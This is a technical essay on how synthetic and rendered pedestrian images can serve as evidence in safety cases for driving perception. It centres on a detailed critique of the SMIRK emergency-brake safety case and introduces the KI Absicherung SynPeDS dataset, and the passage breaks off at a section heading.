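# Synthetic and simulated data as evidence for the safety of driving perception

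## How rendered images enter a safety argument

Pedestrian detection is the task of locating people in camera images. Automatic emergency brakes and automated vehicles depend on it because they cannot react to a person the software has not found. Developers test detectors, the trained models that locate people, on street recordings in which annotators have marked the pedestrians by hand. They also test them on synthetic data, which is images or other sensor data produced by a renderer, a reconstruction or a generative model instead of a sensor. Synthetic tests are attractive because the scenes that matter most for safety are rare on real roads and dangerous to stage. But finding rendered pedestrians does not by itself show that a detector will find real ones, so anyone who uses the result as safety evidence has to explain why it should hold for people on the street.

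### How a test scores a detector

A test set consists of images and, for every pedestrian in them, a true box, the rectangle that encloses the person. The detector returns predicted boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tester picks a confidence threshold, discards every box that scores below it, and compares the rest with the true boxes. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, apply the usual rule that a predicted box matches a true one if their IoU exceeds 0.5. A true box with a match is a hit, and a true box without one is a miss. A predicted box that matches nobody is a false alarm, and so is a second box on a person who already has a match. The miss rate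 is then

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

which equals one minus recall.

Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is one third. The test records a miss and a false alarm, although the detector plainly reacted to the person. What counts as a miss is therefore partly a convention, which will matter when the labels come from a machine.

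A miss rate also means little without its threshold, because lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits and adds false alarms. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of how pose and occlusion affect detection, reports miss rates for each subgroup of pedestrians at four thresholds from 0 to 0.75. Benchmarks often use the log-average miss rate instead, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image.

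A detector's measured miss rate also depends on which pedestrians are counted. In CityPersons, a benchmark of real street images, the customary "reasonable" subset contains people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. Feifel and colleagues list ten detectors from 2018 to 2022 with log-average miss rates between 8.7 and 11 per cent on that subset. For heavily hidden people, the available figures for the same detectors range from about 33 to 53 per cent. The customary filter can also exclude someone standing directly in front of the car, so Feifel and colleagues define a foreground group by braking distance. At 30 km/h this distance is 22 metres, made up of 4 metres for processing time, 12 for braking on a slippery road and 6 in fixed additions. A pedestrian at that distance is roughly 190 pixels tall in the benchmark's camera. An average over all pedestrians hides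 the difference between missing a clearly visible person of that size and missing a distant face in a crowd.

### From a 3D scene to a labelled image

A renderer computes an image from a 3D scene, a light model and a camera model. The scene contains the shapes of the street, cars and people, and their materials, which determine how each surface reflects light. The light model specifies the sun, sky and lamps, and the camera model specifies the viewpoint, lens and sensor. The renderer either traces the paths that light takes between the surfaces and the camera, or projects the surfaces onto the image plane with simpler shading, which is faster but less exact.

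*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline for traffic signs in unusual detail. A generative network adds dirt and scratches to each sign. The program then randomises the surface roughness and camera angle, lights the scene with one of 327 surroundings and, in three quarters of the images, adds a tree to cast shadows. Finally, it imitates the camera's defects: wrong exposure and white balance, the blur of a particular 35 mm lens, flare, noise, motion blur, and the artefacts from converting the sensor's colour mosaic into a full-colour picture. The steps are much the same for a pedestrian image, with a clothed, posed human figure in place of the sign.

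Labeling a rendered image takes almost no work, because the program placed every object and can record which pixels belong to each one and draw a box around them. By contrast, Sielemann and colleagues cite an average of 90 minutes to annotate and check one image by hand at the pixel level in Cityscapes, a large set of German street recordings.

The main reason to use rendered images is that enough real data can be impractical to collect; cost matters less. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car, a clear safety concern for which nobody can practicably collect data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that brute-force testing would require an infeasible amount of recorded data to show that machine perception is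 safer than human perception, and mentions synthetic data as one possible solution. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026), a dataset of crossing pedestrians from the CARLA driving simulator, is likewise intended to provide exact labels, a controllable mix of cases, and systematic coverage of rare events.

Rendering also lets a tester change one condition, such as the light, and leave everything else alone. On a real street, dusk comes with headlights, wet asphalt and a different crowd, so a drop in performance at dusk has many possible causes. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this using synthetic data as a probe. Sielemann and colleagues used it to isolate the effect of motion blur, which no collection of photographs would do. They took a classifier trained on real signs, tested it on rendered signs with no, medium and strong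 blur, and measured robustness scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84.

### Training is the easier use

Most work on synthetic data concerns training. For example, models trained only on *MOTSynth* (2021), a large rendered dataset of urban pedestrians, reached state-of-the-art results on MOT17, a benchmark of real video. Testing on real video also checked the quality of the rendered images, since poor images would have lowered the models' scores.

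That safeguard disappears with synthetic *test* data, because the model's performance is then measured on the rendered images themselves. The traffic-sign experiments show the difference. Rendered signs worked very well as training data, since a network trained only on them classified 98.3 per cent of real signs correctly, close to the 99.9 per cent of a network trained on real signs. But the network that scored 99.9 per cent on real signs scored only 89.4 per cent on rendered ones. A developer who had only the rendered test would have put its error rate at 10.6 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, about a hundred times too high.

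Part of that factor may come from harder scenes rather than unrealistic pictures, since the rendered set contains deliberately added shadows, extra signs on the same pole and steep camera angles. Sielemann and colleagues read the margin as a sign of how demanding their images are, but the two test sets differ in too many ways to separate the explanations. The comparison also uses cropped signs, not pedestrians in a street. Sielemann and colleagues still conclude that the requirements for test data are "considerably higher" than for training data, because a test has to relate effects on synthetic images to effects on unseen real images.

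There is another reason not to assume that synthetic images good for training are also good for testing. A review by Hofmeijer and colleagues reports that, in several studies, more variety in synthetic training images helped more than greater realism. A model may learn well from streets with absurd colours and impossible lighting, but a miss rate measured on those streets does not correspond to any real road. The review also finds that synthetic data has been studied considerably less for validation and testing than for training.

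### Where the gap comes from

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a model behaves on synthetic data and how it behaves on real data showing the same kind of scene. People cannot judge the size of this gap by looking at the images, because a detector may produce the same output for an artificial-looking image as for a real one, but a different output for a synthetic image that looks realistic.

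Some of the gap between rendered and real images comes from how the sensor, light and materials are simulated. When a woman in a dark coat crosses an unlit road at night, a real camera amplifies its weak signal, and the resulting grain can hide the outline of her coat. A renderer with a crude noise model leaves that outline clean, so the detector finds her. Fine texture is also a known weakness of synthetic images. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work that found they vary less than real images in their high-frequency components, probably because their textures are less varied.

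Content is what the scenes contain and how often. If the library of figures holds only upright adults who walk alone, the test will never include a child crouching between parked cars to pick up a ball, even if every image is optically perfect. Proportions also matter, because a test set in which half the crossings happen at dusk will give a different average result from a city in which a tenth of them do.

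Problems with labels are easier to overlook because a renderer's labels are exact, but they are exact only relative to a rule. If a parked car hides all but the upper 45 per cent of a man's body, a simple program still draws the box down to his feet, because the scene file contains all of him. A human annotator who follows a different rule draws it around the visible part. A detector that also boxes the visible part has an IoU of about 0.45 with the first label and close to 1 with the second, so the same output counts as a miss in the rendered test and a hit in the recorded test. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the data requirements to specify where the label goes when a pedestrian is partly hidden.

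### Where the test sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a driving function, the environment is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and objects it was designed for. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines. A goal is a claim, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe in its ODD". Engineers place sub-goals below it as premises, claiming that if these are all true, the goal is true. They keep dividing goals until each is narrow enough to rest directly on an item of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. They can also attach context and assumptions. An assumption is a statement they deliberately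 leave unsupported. As the standard notes, writing an argument in GSN does not make it sound.

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi have since published it in a peer-reviewed journal, as *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025). It has six stages, from scoping to deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency brake and counts 34 items of safety evidence from the process. The 2021 AMLAS guidance gives an example of how a system requirement leads to a model requirement and then to evidence. The system requirement is that the vehicle, 50 metres from a crossing, shall identify the pedestrians on or near it. The model requirement is measurable, for example that the model shall recognise the presence of any person in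 the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The safety argument then sets the goal that the model meets this requirement on verification data, which its developers must not have seen. The test results are the evidence for that goal, which the argument calls the solution.

A test on rendered images enters the safety argument at the lowest level, as evidence. Even if the detector fulfils the requirement on those images, it does not follow that it fulfils the requirement in its operational design domain (ODD). The argument also needs the premise that the result carries over from the images to the road. Tests on recorded images need a similar premise, since recordings from last summer do not show the traffic of next winter, but the camera, the light and the people in them were real.

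AMLAS addresses the transfer premise in two stages. In the data stage, developers must identify the gaps between simulation and reality and demonstrate that these are "not material in the construction of a safe system". In the verification stage, they must show that the test platform and test environment represent the operational platform well enough, but the guidance does not develop this goal. AMLAS therefore shows developers where the transfer argument belongs but gives them no pattern for writing it. The notation also allows them to enter transfer as an assumption without support. The diagram would still be correct, but every claim above the test result would depend on that assumption. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) notes that "fundamental concerns remain" about virtual testing as a strong safety argument, and proposes a formal measure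 of fidelity, meaning how closely synthetic data match real data in a stated respect.

Projects still publish synthetic test data without arguing that results on it transfer to real driving. In August 2025 AITHENA, a European Union research project, issued a data card for *Synthetic data set generated using Simcenter Prescan*, a set of 849 files from Siemens in which a rendered pedestrian crosses in front of a vehicle. The set contains camera images, lidar and radar data and an ideal depth map, with entirely machine-generated labels. The card recommends the data for developing and testing algorithms for tracking, sensor fusion and depth estimation. Ticked boxes on the card confirm that the labels, images and file format were checked, but it lists no evaluation of any model, and the entry under "Known Caveats" is "None". The dataset was not presented as a safety case, so anyone who tests on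 it and wants to cite the result has to supply the whole transfer argument.

### Three claims from one result

How well results on rendered images must transfer to real ones depends on what the safety argument is meant to establish. In an invented example, a detector finds 970 of 1,000 rendered pedestrians. It misses 5 of the 500 shown in daylight and 25 of the 500 shown at dusk.

The failure-finding claim is that a failure seen on synthetic data also occurs on real data. If 12 of the 30 missed pedestrians were pushing bicycles, the claim would be that the detector also misses real people pushing bicycles. Refuting it would require recording enough such people in comparable conditions and showing that the detector finds them as reliably as other pedestrians. The claim does not need a highly realistic renderer, and a false lead wastes only some engineering time. It also fits the view of Hawkins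 and colleagues that verification data should push a model to its breaking point by finding realistic ways for it to fail. However, the claim does not use the 970 hits, and failures that the renderer cannot provoke stay hidden, so finding no failures would not show that the detector is safe.

The comparative claim is that an ordering found on synthetic data also holds on real data, for example that dusk is harder than daylight for this detector. If a second detector finds only 940 of the same pedestrians, the claim could also be that the first detector is better on the road. A real test would refute the claim if the order reversed by more than chance explains. The claim can be true even if the absolute figures are badly wrong. Real miss rates of 4 and 20 per cent would preserve the order of synthetic rates of 1 and 5 per cent. But the claim can fail if the gap between synthetic and real data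 affects the two sides differently, as when the renderer makes dusk too dark or its textures happen to suit the first detector. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite results suggesting that simulated environments reproduce many of the trends of real tests, but add that any such conclusion depends on how representative and faithful the simulation is.

The rate claim is that a failure rate measured on synthetic data equals or bounds the rate on real data. In the example, the detector would miss 3 per cent of pedestrians on the road, or at most 3 per cent. A representative real sample with a clearly higher miss rate would refute both versions, and one with a clearly lower rate would refute the claim of equality. A numerical requirement needs this kind of claim, which is by far the most demanding. With 30 misses in 1,000, ordinary statistics put the underlying rate between roughly 2 and 4 per cent, but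 only for pedestrians rendered by the same generator. Rendering a million more would narrow that interval without reducing any difference between the synthetic and real miss rates. Even flawless images would not be enough, because the real rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 5 per cent at dusk, and nine tenths of the pedestrians in the ODD cross by day, the true rate is 1.4 per cent. If four fifths cross at dusk, it is 4.2 per cent, which exceeds the claimed bound of 3 per cent.

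## SMIRK, a safety case that stays inside the simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator, so a failure rate measured on the simulator's rendered pedestrians does not need to transfer to the road. A group of Swedish companies and research institutes built it. Markus Borg and nine co-authors set out the safety case for its machine-learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believe this is the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not help devise the method. The paper reports its test counts in unusual detail, so readers can recompute most of the results.

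### An emergency brake for an empty country road

The simulated car has a radar and a forward-facing camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates how soon the car would hit each of them if neither changed speed or direction. When that time drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the detector, YOLOv5s, a small version of a popular open-source network. If the detector returns a box with a confidence above 0.448, a second network, an autoencoder, checks the contents of the box. The car brakes only if the box passes this check, and always at full force.

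An autoencoder compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The one in SMIRK reduces the contents of the box to 1,024 numbers. Its training images show almost nothing but pedestrians, so it should reconstruct pedestrians well and unfamiliar objects badly. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004, and a rejected object stays rejected regardless of later images. SMIRK skips the check for objects closer than 10 metres, because the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person at that range.

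The team added the autoencoder because of its hazard analysis, which found two ways for the component to cause harm. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract a sudden full stop. The team therefore wanted extra protection against false alarms, although any filter that discards boxes will sometimes discard one that contains a pedestrian.

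The ODD is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, a gravel shoulder and open green fields. The weather is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The team wrote six measurable performance requirements for this world. The component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, miss no more than 7 per cent of them within 50 metres, and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. The other three cover repeated misses in consecutive images, the error in the pedestrian's position and the processing speed. The 93 per cent comes from the worked example in the AMLAS guidance. The team confirmed in trials that SMIRK could reach it, but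 did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

### Eight figures and 4,928 scripted runs

The team took eight human figures from Pro-SiVIC's object catalogue, a library of ready-made models: three women and three men in casual, business casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. A script sent each figure through the same 616 scenarios in front of a stationary car. In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances between 10 and 100 metres. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it, at one of four speeds and seven sideways offsets. The virtual camera sampled the resulting 4,928 runs ten times a second.

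The team used five geometric shapes as non-pedestrian examples: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. AI Sweden, the non-profit organisation that hosts the images, states on its web page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* that all five are grey. Each shape crosses the road in 20 scenarios, always at a right angle and at 4 metres per second.

The team split the data by figure. The networks trained on the development data, which contained the casual man, the business-casual woman, the businessman and the cylinder. The developers ran their own tests with the casual woman, the business-casual man, the sphere and the cone. A separate company that had not helped develop the model led the final verification, using the businesswoman, the boy, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. This split is stricter than holding back a random tenth of the images, because the people used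 in verification are new to the detector. The set of people is still small, and because training started without pre-trained weights, the detector learned human appearance from only three rendered figures.

### Results against the requirements

The verification set contains 208,884 images, 202,712 of them with a pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results for the detector alone and for the detector followed by the autoencoder:

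| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeds the limit on false alarms, so the safety case depends on the autoencoder. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the limit was 50.

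Some of these figures need correction, though the corrections don't change any verdict. The paper divides hits and misses by all images in the distance range, including those that show no pedestrian. Within 80 metres there are 158,066 images but only 152,186 pedestrians, so the correct hit rates are 99.9 per cent without the autoencoder and 98.0 per cent with it. The miss rates within 50 metres rise slightly, to 0.19 per cent without it and 3.4 per cent with it. The paper also gives two counts of the misses within 50 metres with the autoencoder, 2,972 in one table and 2,927 in another. The correct count is 2,927, because the detector alone hit 86,847 pedestrians at that range and missed 165, a total of 87,012, and with the autoencoder there were 84,085 hits. The figure of 2,972 is the count for 80 metres, apparently copied into the wrong row.

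The specification requires that, in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the component miss pedestrians in no more than one image. That allows 1 per cent of sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results table applies a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK with its autoencoder has a rate of 2.3 per cent, which is within the table's limit but above the specification's.

The system also misses a larger share of pedestrians at the edge of the image than the overall averages suggest. In 1,031 images, the pedestrian's bounding box touches the border because the person is entering or leaving the camera's view. The team calls these pedestrians occluded, although the ODD contains nothing that could stand in front of them. The detector alone missed 165 of them (16 per cent), and the detector with the autoencoder missed 226 (22 per cent). The team records this weakness in the paper's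 log of erroneous behaviour and describes it as expected.

The detector's misses within 50 metres also total 165. At that distance the camera covers about 20 metres to each side, so a person at the edge of the picture must be closer, and the two counts almost certainly refer to the same images. If so, the detector alone found all of the roughly 86,000 fully visible pedestrians within 50 metres. That result mainly reflects how easy the scene is, with a single pedestrian on a bare road in full daylight.

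### The construction worker

Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false alarms, including all those caused by the cube and the pyramid, and added 2,762 misses. Of these misses, 13 involved the businesswoman, 203 the boy and 2,546 the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data.

The paper treats the boy as the most troublesome case and checks the requirements for him separately. SMIRK meets them, missing him in 0.81 per cent of images within 50 metres. Beyond 80 metres, outside the range of the requirements, it missed him in 24 per cent of images because he occupied so few pixels. The paper has no such check for the construction worker, but one can be made from the published counts. All the misses that the autoencoder added lie within 50 metres. Every figure walks the same routes, so about a third of the 87,012 pedestrian images at that range, or 29,000, must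 show the worker. SMIRK with its autoencoder therefore missed him in about 9 per cent of them, more than the permitted 7 per cent.

The 7 per cent limit applies to all pedestrians together, so SMIRK still meets that requirement as written. But another requirement is that the component identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, and the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The rejections of the construction worker are evidence against that conclusion, even inside the simulator. His clothes probably caused them, since the autoencoder had been trained on figures in casual and business dress.

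This is also the result in the safety case that would be most useful to someone building a real braking system. A filter that rejects unfamiliar objects may also reject a person in unfamiliar clothing, and anyone who uses such a filter can test for this by filming road workers. The finding supports a failure-finding claim, and the team discovered it because they had kept the worker out of the training data.

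### Why 208,884 images are not 208,884 tests

A standard confidence interval for the detector's miss rate within 50 metres, 165 out of 87,012, runs from about 0.16 to 0.22 per cent. This assumes that each image is a separate trial, which the SMIRK images are not. The pedestrian images come from three figures and 1,848 scripted runs (three times 616), an average of 110 images per run. A pedestrian who walks at 1 metre per second moves 10 centimetres between images, while the road, fields and light stay the same. If the detector finds her in one image, it will almost certainly find her in the next.

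The misses cluster strongly in the published counts. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrians. If those misses had been independent, about three of the 152,395 five-image sequences would have contained two or more of them, but the team counted 201 such sequences.

Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

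Here $n$ is the number of images, $m$ the number in each cluster, and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two images from the same cluster. If $\rho$ is 0, every image counts as an independent observation, and if it is 1, each whole cluster counts as only one. With runs of 110 images and a correlation of 0.5, the 202,712 pedestrian images carry as much information as about 3,700 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as 1,848 independent images, one for each run.

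The runs are also not independent of one another. The 616 scenarios follow only 154 different paths, each at four speeds, and the crossings from the right mirror those from the left. Most importantly, each figure appears in about 67,600 images. If the results for two images of the same figure had a correlation of only 0.01, because some figures are slightly easier to detect than others, clusters this large would reduce the effective number of images to about 300. The gap between the construction worker and the other two figures suggests that the correlation is above 0.01 when the autoencoder is in place.

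The dependence matters more for some claims than for others. The scenarios cover angles, distances and speeds thoroughly, so they give ample evidence about these three pedestrian figures on this road, but for a claim about people in general the sample size is three. Suppose the three had been drawn at random from all pedestrians and SMIRK had handled each of them well. At the 95 per cent confidence level, we still could not rule out that it handles 63 per cent of people badly, because three good draws would then have a probability of 0.37 cubed, or about 5 per cent. More runs with the same figures would not change the 63 per cent.

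The team knew of the problem during development and kept images from the same run together when it split the development data into training and tuning sets, so that nearly identical images would not appear in both. The paper also reports its rates as plain percentages without intervals, so it does not treat the number of images as a measure of confidence, though a reader might wrongly do so.

### Braking tests with two collisions

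AMLAS also requires tests of the component inside the complete system. The team described a pedestrian encounter by six properties, including starting point, figure, walking speed and car speed, which allow 2,430 combinations. It selected 25 that together cover every pair of values. These catch failures caused by two conditions together, such as a child and a fast car, but can miss failures that need three. Another 13 scenarios put a geometric shape in the car's path. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent in the numerical values.

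SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time at the first image after the time to collision had fallen below four seconds, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the businesswoman starts 20 metres away and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. They meet after about a second, by which time the car has slowed by 0.01 metres per second. In the other, the casual woman starts 15 metres away, and braking reduces the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. SMIRK never braked for a shape.

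Both runs count as passes, since the criterion was that SMIRK commences braking. This is reasonable for a safety case about the detector, because the car physically had too little room to stop. But it also means that, even in the simulator, passing every test does not mean the car avoided every pedestrian. Four of the 25 scenarios used the businessman, on whom the detector had trained, so these runs are less independent than the image tests.

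### The simulator as the operating environment

Developers following AMLAS justify their data under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevance concerns whether the images resemble what the system will meet in use, so a project with real cameras would discuss the simulation-to-reality gap under that heading. The SMIRK team established relevance mainly by reviewing the scripts that generated the images, and also inspected a sample by hand. A code review can show that the virtual camera has the right position and resolution, and that each image contains a road and at most one pedestrian. This is enough for SMIRK because the brake will receive its images from the same virtual camera on the same virtual road.

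Accuracy concerns the labels, which the team generated with a script that drew the smallest possible box around the pixels the simulator had recorded as the pedestrian. The paper shows a case in which the detector boxed the visible part of a person but scored an IoU of only 0.3, apparently because a single stray pixel below the visible arm had stretched the ground-truth box far downwards. No human annotator would have recorded this as an error, and it would not have stopped the car from braking.

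Completeness requires images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. A team would normally identify these types by observing traffic or studying accident records. The SMIRK team instead defined the population as the people it found in the Pro-SiVIC object catalogue, so data drawn from the catalogue represent the population by definition. All children in this population are boys and all road workers are men, because the catalogue contains no others.

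The team compared its eight pedestrian figures with Swedish accident statistics and found a fair match. Men make up 57 per cent of pedestrians killed and 50 per cent of the figures, and people under 20 make up 12 per cent of those killed and 12.5 per cent of the figures. But that 12.5 per cent is a single figure, a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt, who represents everybody from toddlers to nineteen-year-olds. Matching the proportions does not add variety within each group.

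SMIRK also trivially meets the AMLAS requirement that the test platform represent the operational platform, since both are Pro-SiVIC. Making the simulator the place where the system operates removes the gap between simulation and reality from the safety case, without bridging or measuring it.

Inside the simulator, the structure of the argument is sound, apart from the construction worker and the limit on repeated misses. It can even support a claim about a rate, but only for this grid of scenarios, in which a crossing at 10 metres is as frequent as one at 100. The case supports no claim about real roads, and its makers don't say that it does. RISE, the research institute that led the project, states on the software's page that SMIRK must under no circumstances run in a real vehicle. It adds that the project assumes compliance with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic and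 software faults.

Descriptions outside the safety case itself are less careful. AI Sweden mentions the restricted ODD but calls the argument and its evidence "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". Someone who read only that sentence could easily miss that the goals concern eight figures in a simulated field.

### Empty fields and a single radar echo

The team's first lesson concerns negative examples, objects that a detector must learn to ignore. Street photographs already contain them, such as bins, tree trunks and shop-window dummies. In Pro-SiVIC nothing appears unless a script puts it there, and only the clouds change in the SMIRK background, so negative examples had to come from the geometric shapes. About 2 per cent of the development images contain no pedestrian, and most of those show an empty road. Only 0.23 per cent of the development images show the cylinder,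 but the team found these images essential for teaching the detector to distinguish people from shapes.

This limits the false-alarm results far more than the miss rates. A rendered figure has the outline and gait of a person, so detecting it has some connection to the real task. The false alarms that SMIRK avoided were for a grey cube and a grey pyramid. A real country road has signposts, scarecrows, deer and hay bales under plastic, and the test doesn't show how SMIRK would respond to any of them. The team leaves open how to specify requirements for negative examples in simulated data. One difficulty is that the list of things that are not pedestrians is endless, and a simulation can include only those that somebody thought of.

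The team simplified the radar even further, giving all eight figures the catalogue's signature for human bodies and every geometric shape the same spherical signature. The detector receives an image only when the radar triggers it, so a person with a weak echo could go unnoticed however good the detector is. Because the boy and the construction worker return the same echo in SMIRK, no test could reveal such a failure. The team acknowledges that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results of the braking tests. It also points out that anyone can judge how realistic a rendered figure looks, whereas judging a simulated radar echo takes a sensor expert.

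### A worked example and its later use

The paper names three limits on how far its findings extend. First, SMIRK was made for a simulator, and the team has not systematically analysed how the parts of the safety case would carry over to a real car. The team expects the requirements to still apply and the work on data and deployment to change most. Second, SMIRK is a single function with a minimal ODD, whereas a modern car combines many functions. Third, SMIRK is written in Python, which is unsuitable for safety-critical software.

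The team answers the first two mainly by pointing to its long collaboration with industry, which paid half the cost of the projects and considered the work relevant. This is good reason to believe that companies face the problem SMIRK addresses, but it is not evidence about detection on real roads. Because companies were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, the team also largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and it lists this compromise as a threat to validity.

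The better defence is that the team wanted to show what a complete safety case for a machine-learned component looks like and to give other researchers one to examine in detail. Companies rarely publish theirs. The documentation is extensive even for one pedestrian on an empty road, and it includes decisions that a summary would hide, such as where the 93 per cent threshold came from. Developers of a real product could reuse the requirements, the division of data by figure and the layout of the argument, but would have to replace nearly all the evidence. The team recommends comparing SMIRK with tests in the physical world and moving it to other simulators, because similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators.

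Access to the data is narrower than the project first announced. *SMIRK*, a companion paper on the software by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, described all the training data as publicly available, but AI Sweden now offers the images to its partner organisations. The code remains open, so anyone with a Pro-SiVIC licence could in principle generate the images again.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, list SMIRK among the driving systems to which researchers have applied assurance methods such as AMLAS. Their own example is a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that also takes instructions in ordinary language. The top goal of that safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Only a context note attached to the goal states that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator, so a hurried reader of the diagram may miss this restriction.

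In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) set out to sort real videos of people crossing the road by the number of pedestrians, their grouping and their direction. They judged SMIRK not representative enough of city crossings, since it never shows more than one person, so they built an extension, MoreSMIRK, with 104 rendered sequences that show up to three people from each side. A program turns the movement in a video into a pattern like a barcode and looks for the most similar entry in a dictionary made from these sequences.

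Gu and colleagues then tested the program on 158 real sequences from PIE, a set of street videos recorded in Canada. It identified many crossings correctly but sometimes mistook several people for one person, particularly when they were far from the car. In one such sequence, the wrong description had a similarity of 90 per cent and the right one 63 per cent. Gu and colleagues attribute this bias to the rendered pedestrians, whose size and speed are fixed, whereas real people cross at varying distances from the car.

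## KI Absicherung and its rendered pedestrian dataset SynPeDS

KI Absicherung, roughly "safeguarding AI", was a German research project on how to argue that a neural network detects pedestrians safely enough for automated driving. Like the SMIRK team, its partners used images of rendered people, but their target was real city traffic, so they needed a further argument that each result from those images would also hold on real streets.

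### The consortium and its detector

The project ran from July 2019 to June 2022 on a budget of 41 million euros, 19.2 million of it from the German economics ministry. Volkswagen led the consortium, which also included Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, technology companies such as Intel, and eight universities and research institutes. Fraunhofer IAIS, which coordinated the science, lists 24 partners on its web page *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, while Fraunhofer IKS, another research institute in the consortium, gives 28 in *AI assurance*. The list of 24 leaves out the three external technology companies and the project manager, which would account for the difference.

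Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the function under test as the detection of pedestrians in a single camera or lidar frame. The detector does not use earlier frames, so if a woman in full view steps behind a van and only her head remains visible, it has to find her from the head alone. Other parts of the car track people over time and compare the camera with other sensors.

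One of the five subprojects was dedicated to producing synthetic data. According to Fraunhofer IKS, the partners wanted to cover the many ways pedestrians appear in traffic, including cases outside the usual operating conditions. The project used the data for both training and testing. If a detector is trained and tested on images from the same renderer, the test does not measure the simulation-to-reality gap.

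### What SynPeDS contains

In *SynPeDS*, Stauner, Blank and colleagues (2022) presented the project's Synthetic Pedestrian Dataset, designed for the safety analysis of pedestrian detection in urban scenes. They rendered it with two pipelines. One works in real time with simplified shading, like a computer game, and the other is physically based, simulating how light travels through the scene. Because the two make different errors, a tester could in principle check whether a failure appears under both before looking for it on the road. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes another dataset from the same project, with its own sensor simulation.

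SynPeDS consists of camera frames, some with matching lidar point clouds. Its labels give the class of every pixel, the pixels that belong to each object, and two- and three-dimensional bounding boxes. Part of the dataset also has labels for pose and body parts. The metadata describe the circumstances of each image and the properties of each pedestrian in it. Stauner and colleagues say they built some scenarios specifically to cover conditions that matter for safety or make detection harder.

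Alen Smajić's master's thesis, *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (2022), was written at Frankfurt in cooperation with Volkswagen. It used 216,785 rendered images from the project, 145,518 of them for testing. The dataset was still growing at the time, so these counts may not match the published SynPeDS. The images vary in weather, time of day, road surface and camera, and they show people in poses that are rare in recordings.

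The simulation supplied some of the metadata in the thesis. For each image, it recorded the sky (clear, partly clouded or covered), the height of the sun, the wetness of the ground, and the strength of fog, lens flare and vignetting (darkening towards the corners of the picture). For each person, it recorded exactly how much of the body was hidden behind something else, which a human annotator would have to estimate from a photograph. Smajić calculated other properties from the pixels and labels, such as the height of the bounding box or the sharpness of the person's outline.

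### How metadata turn a test into a search

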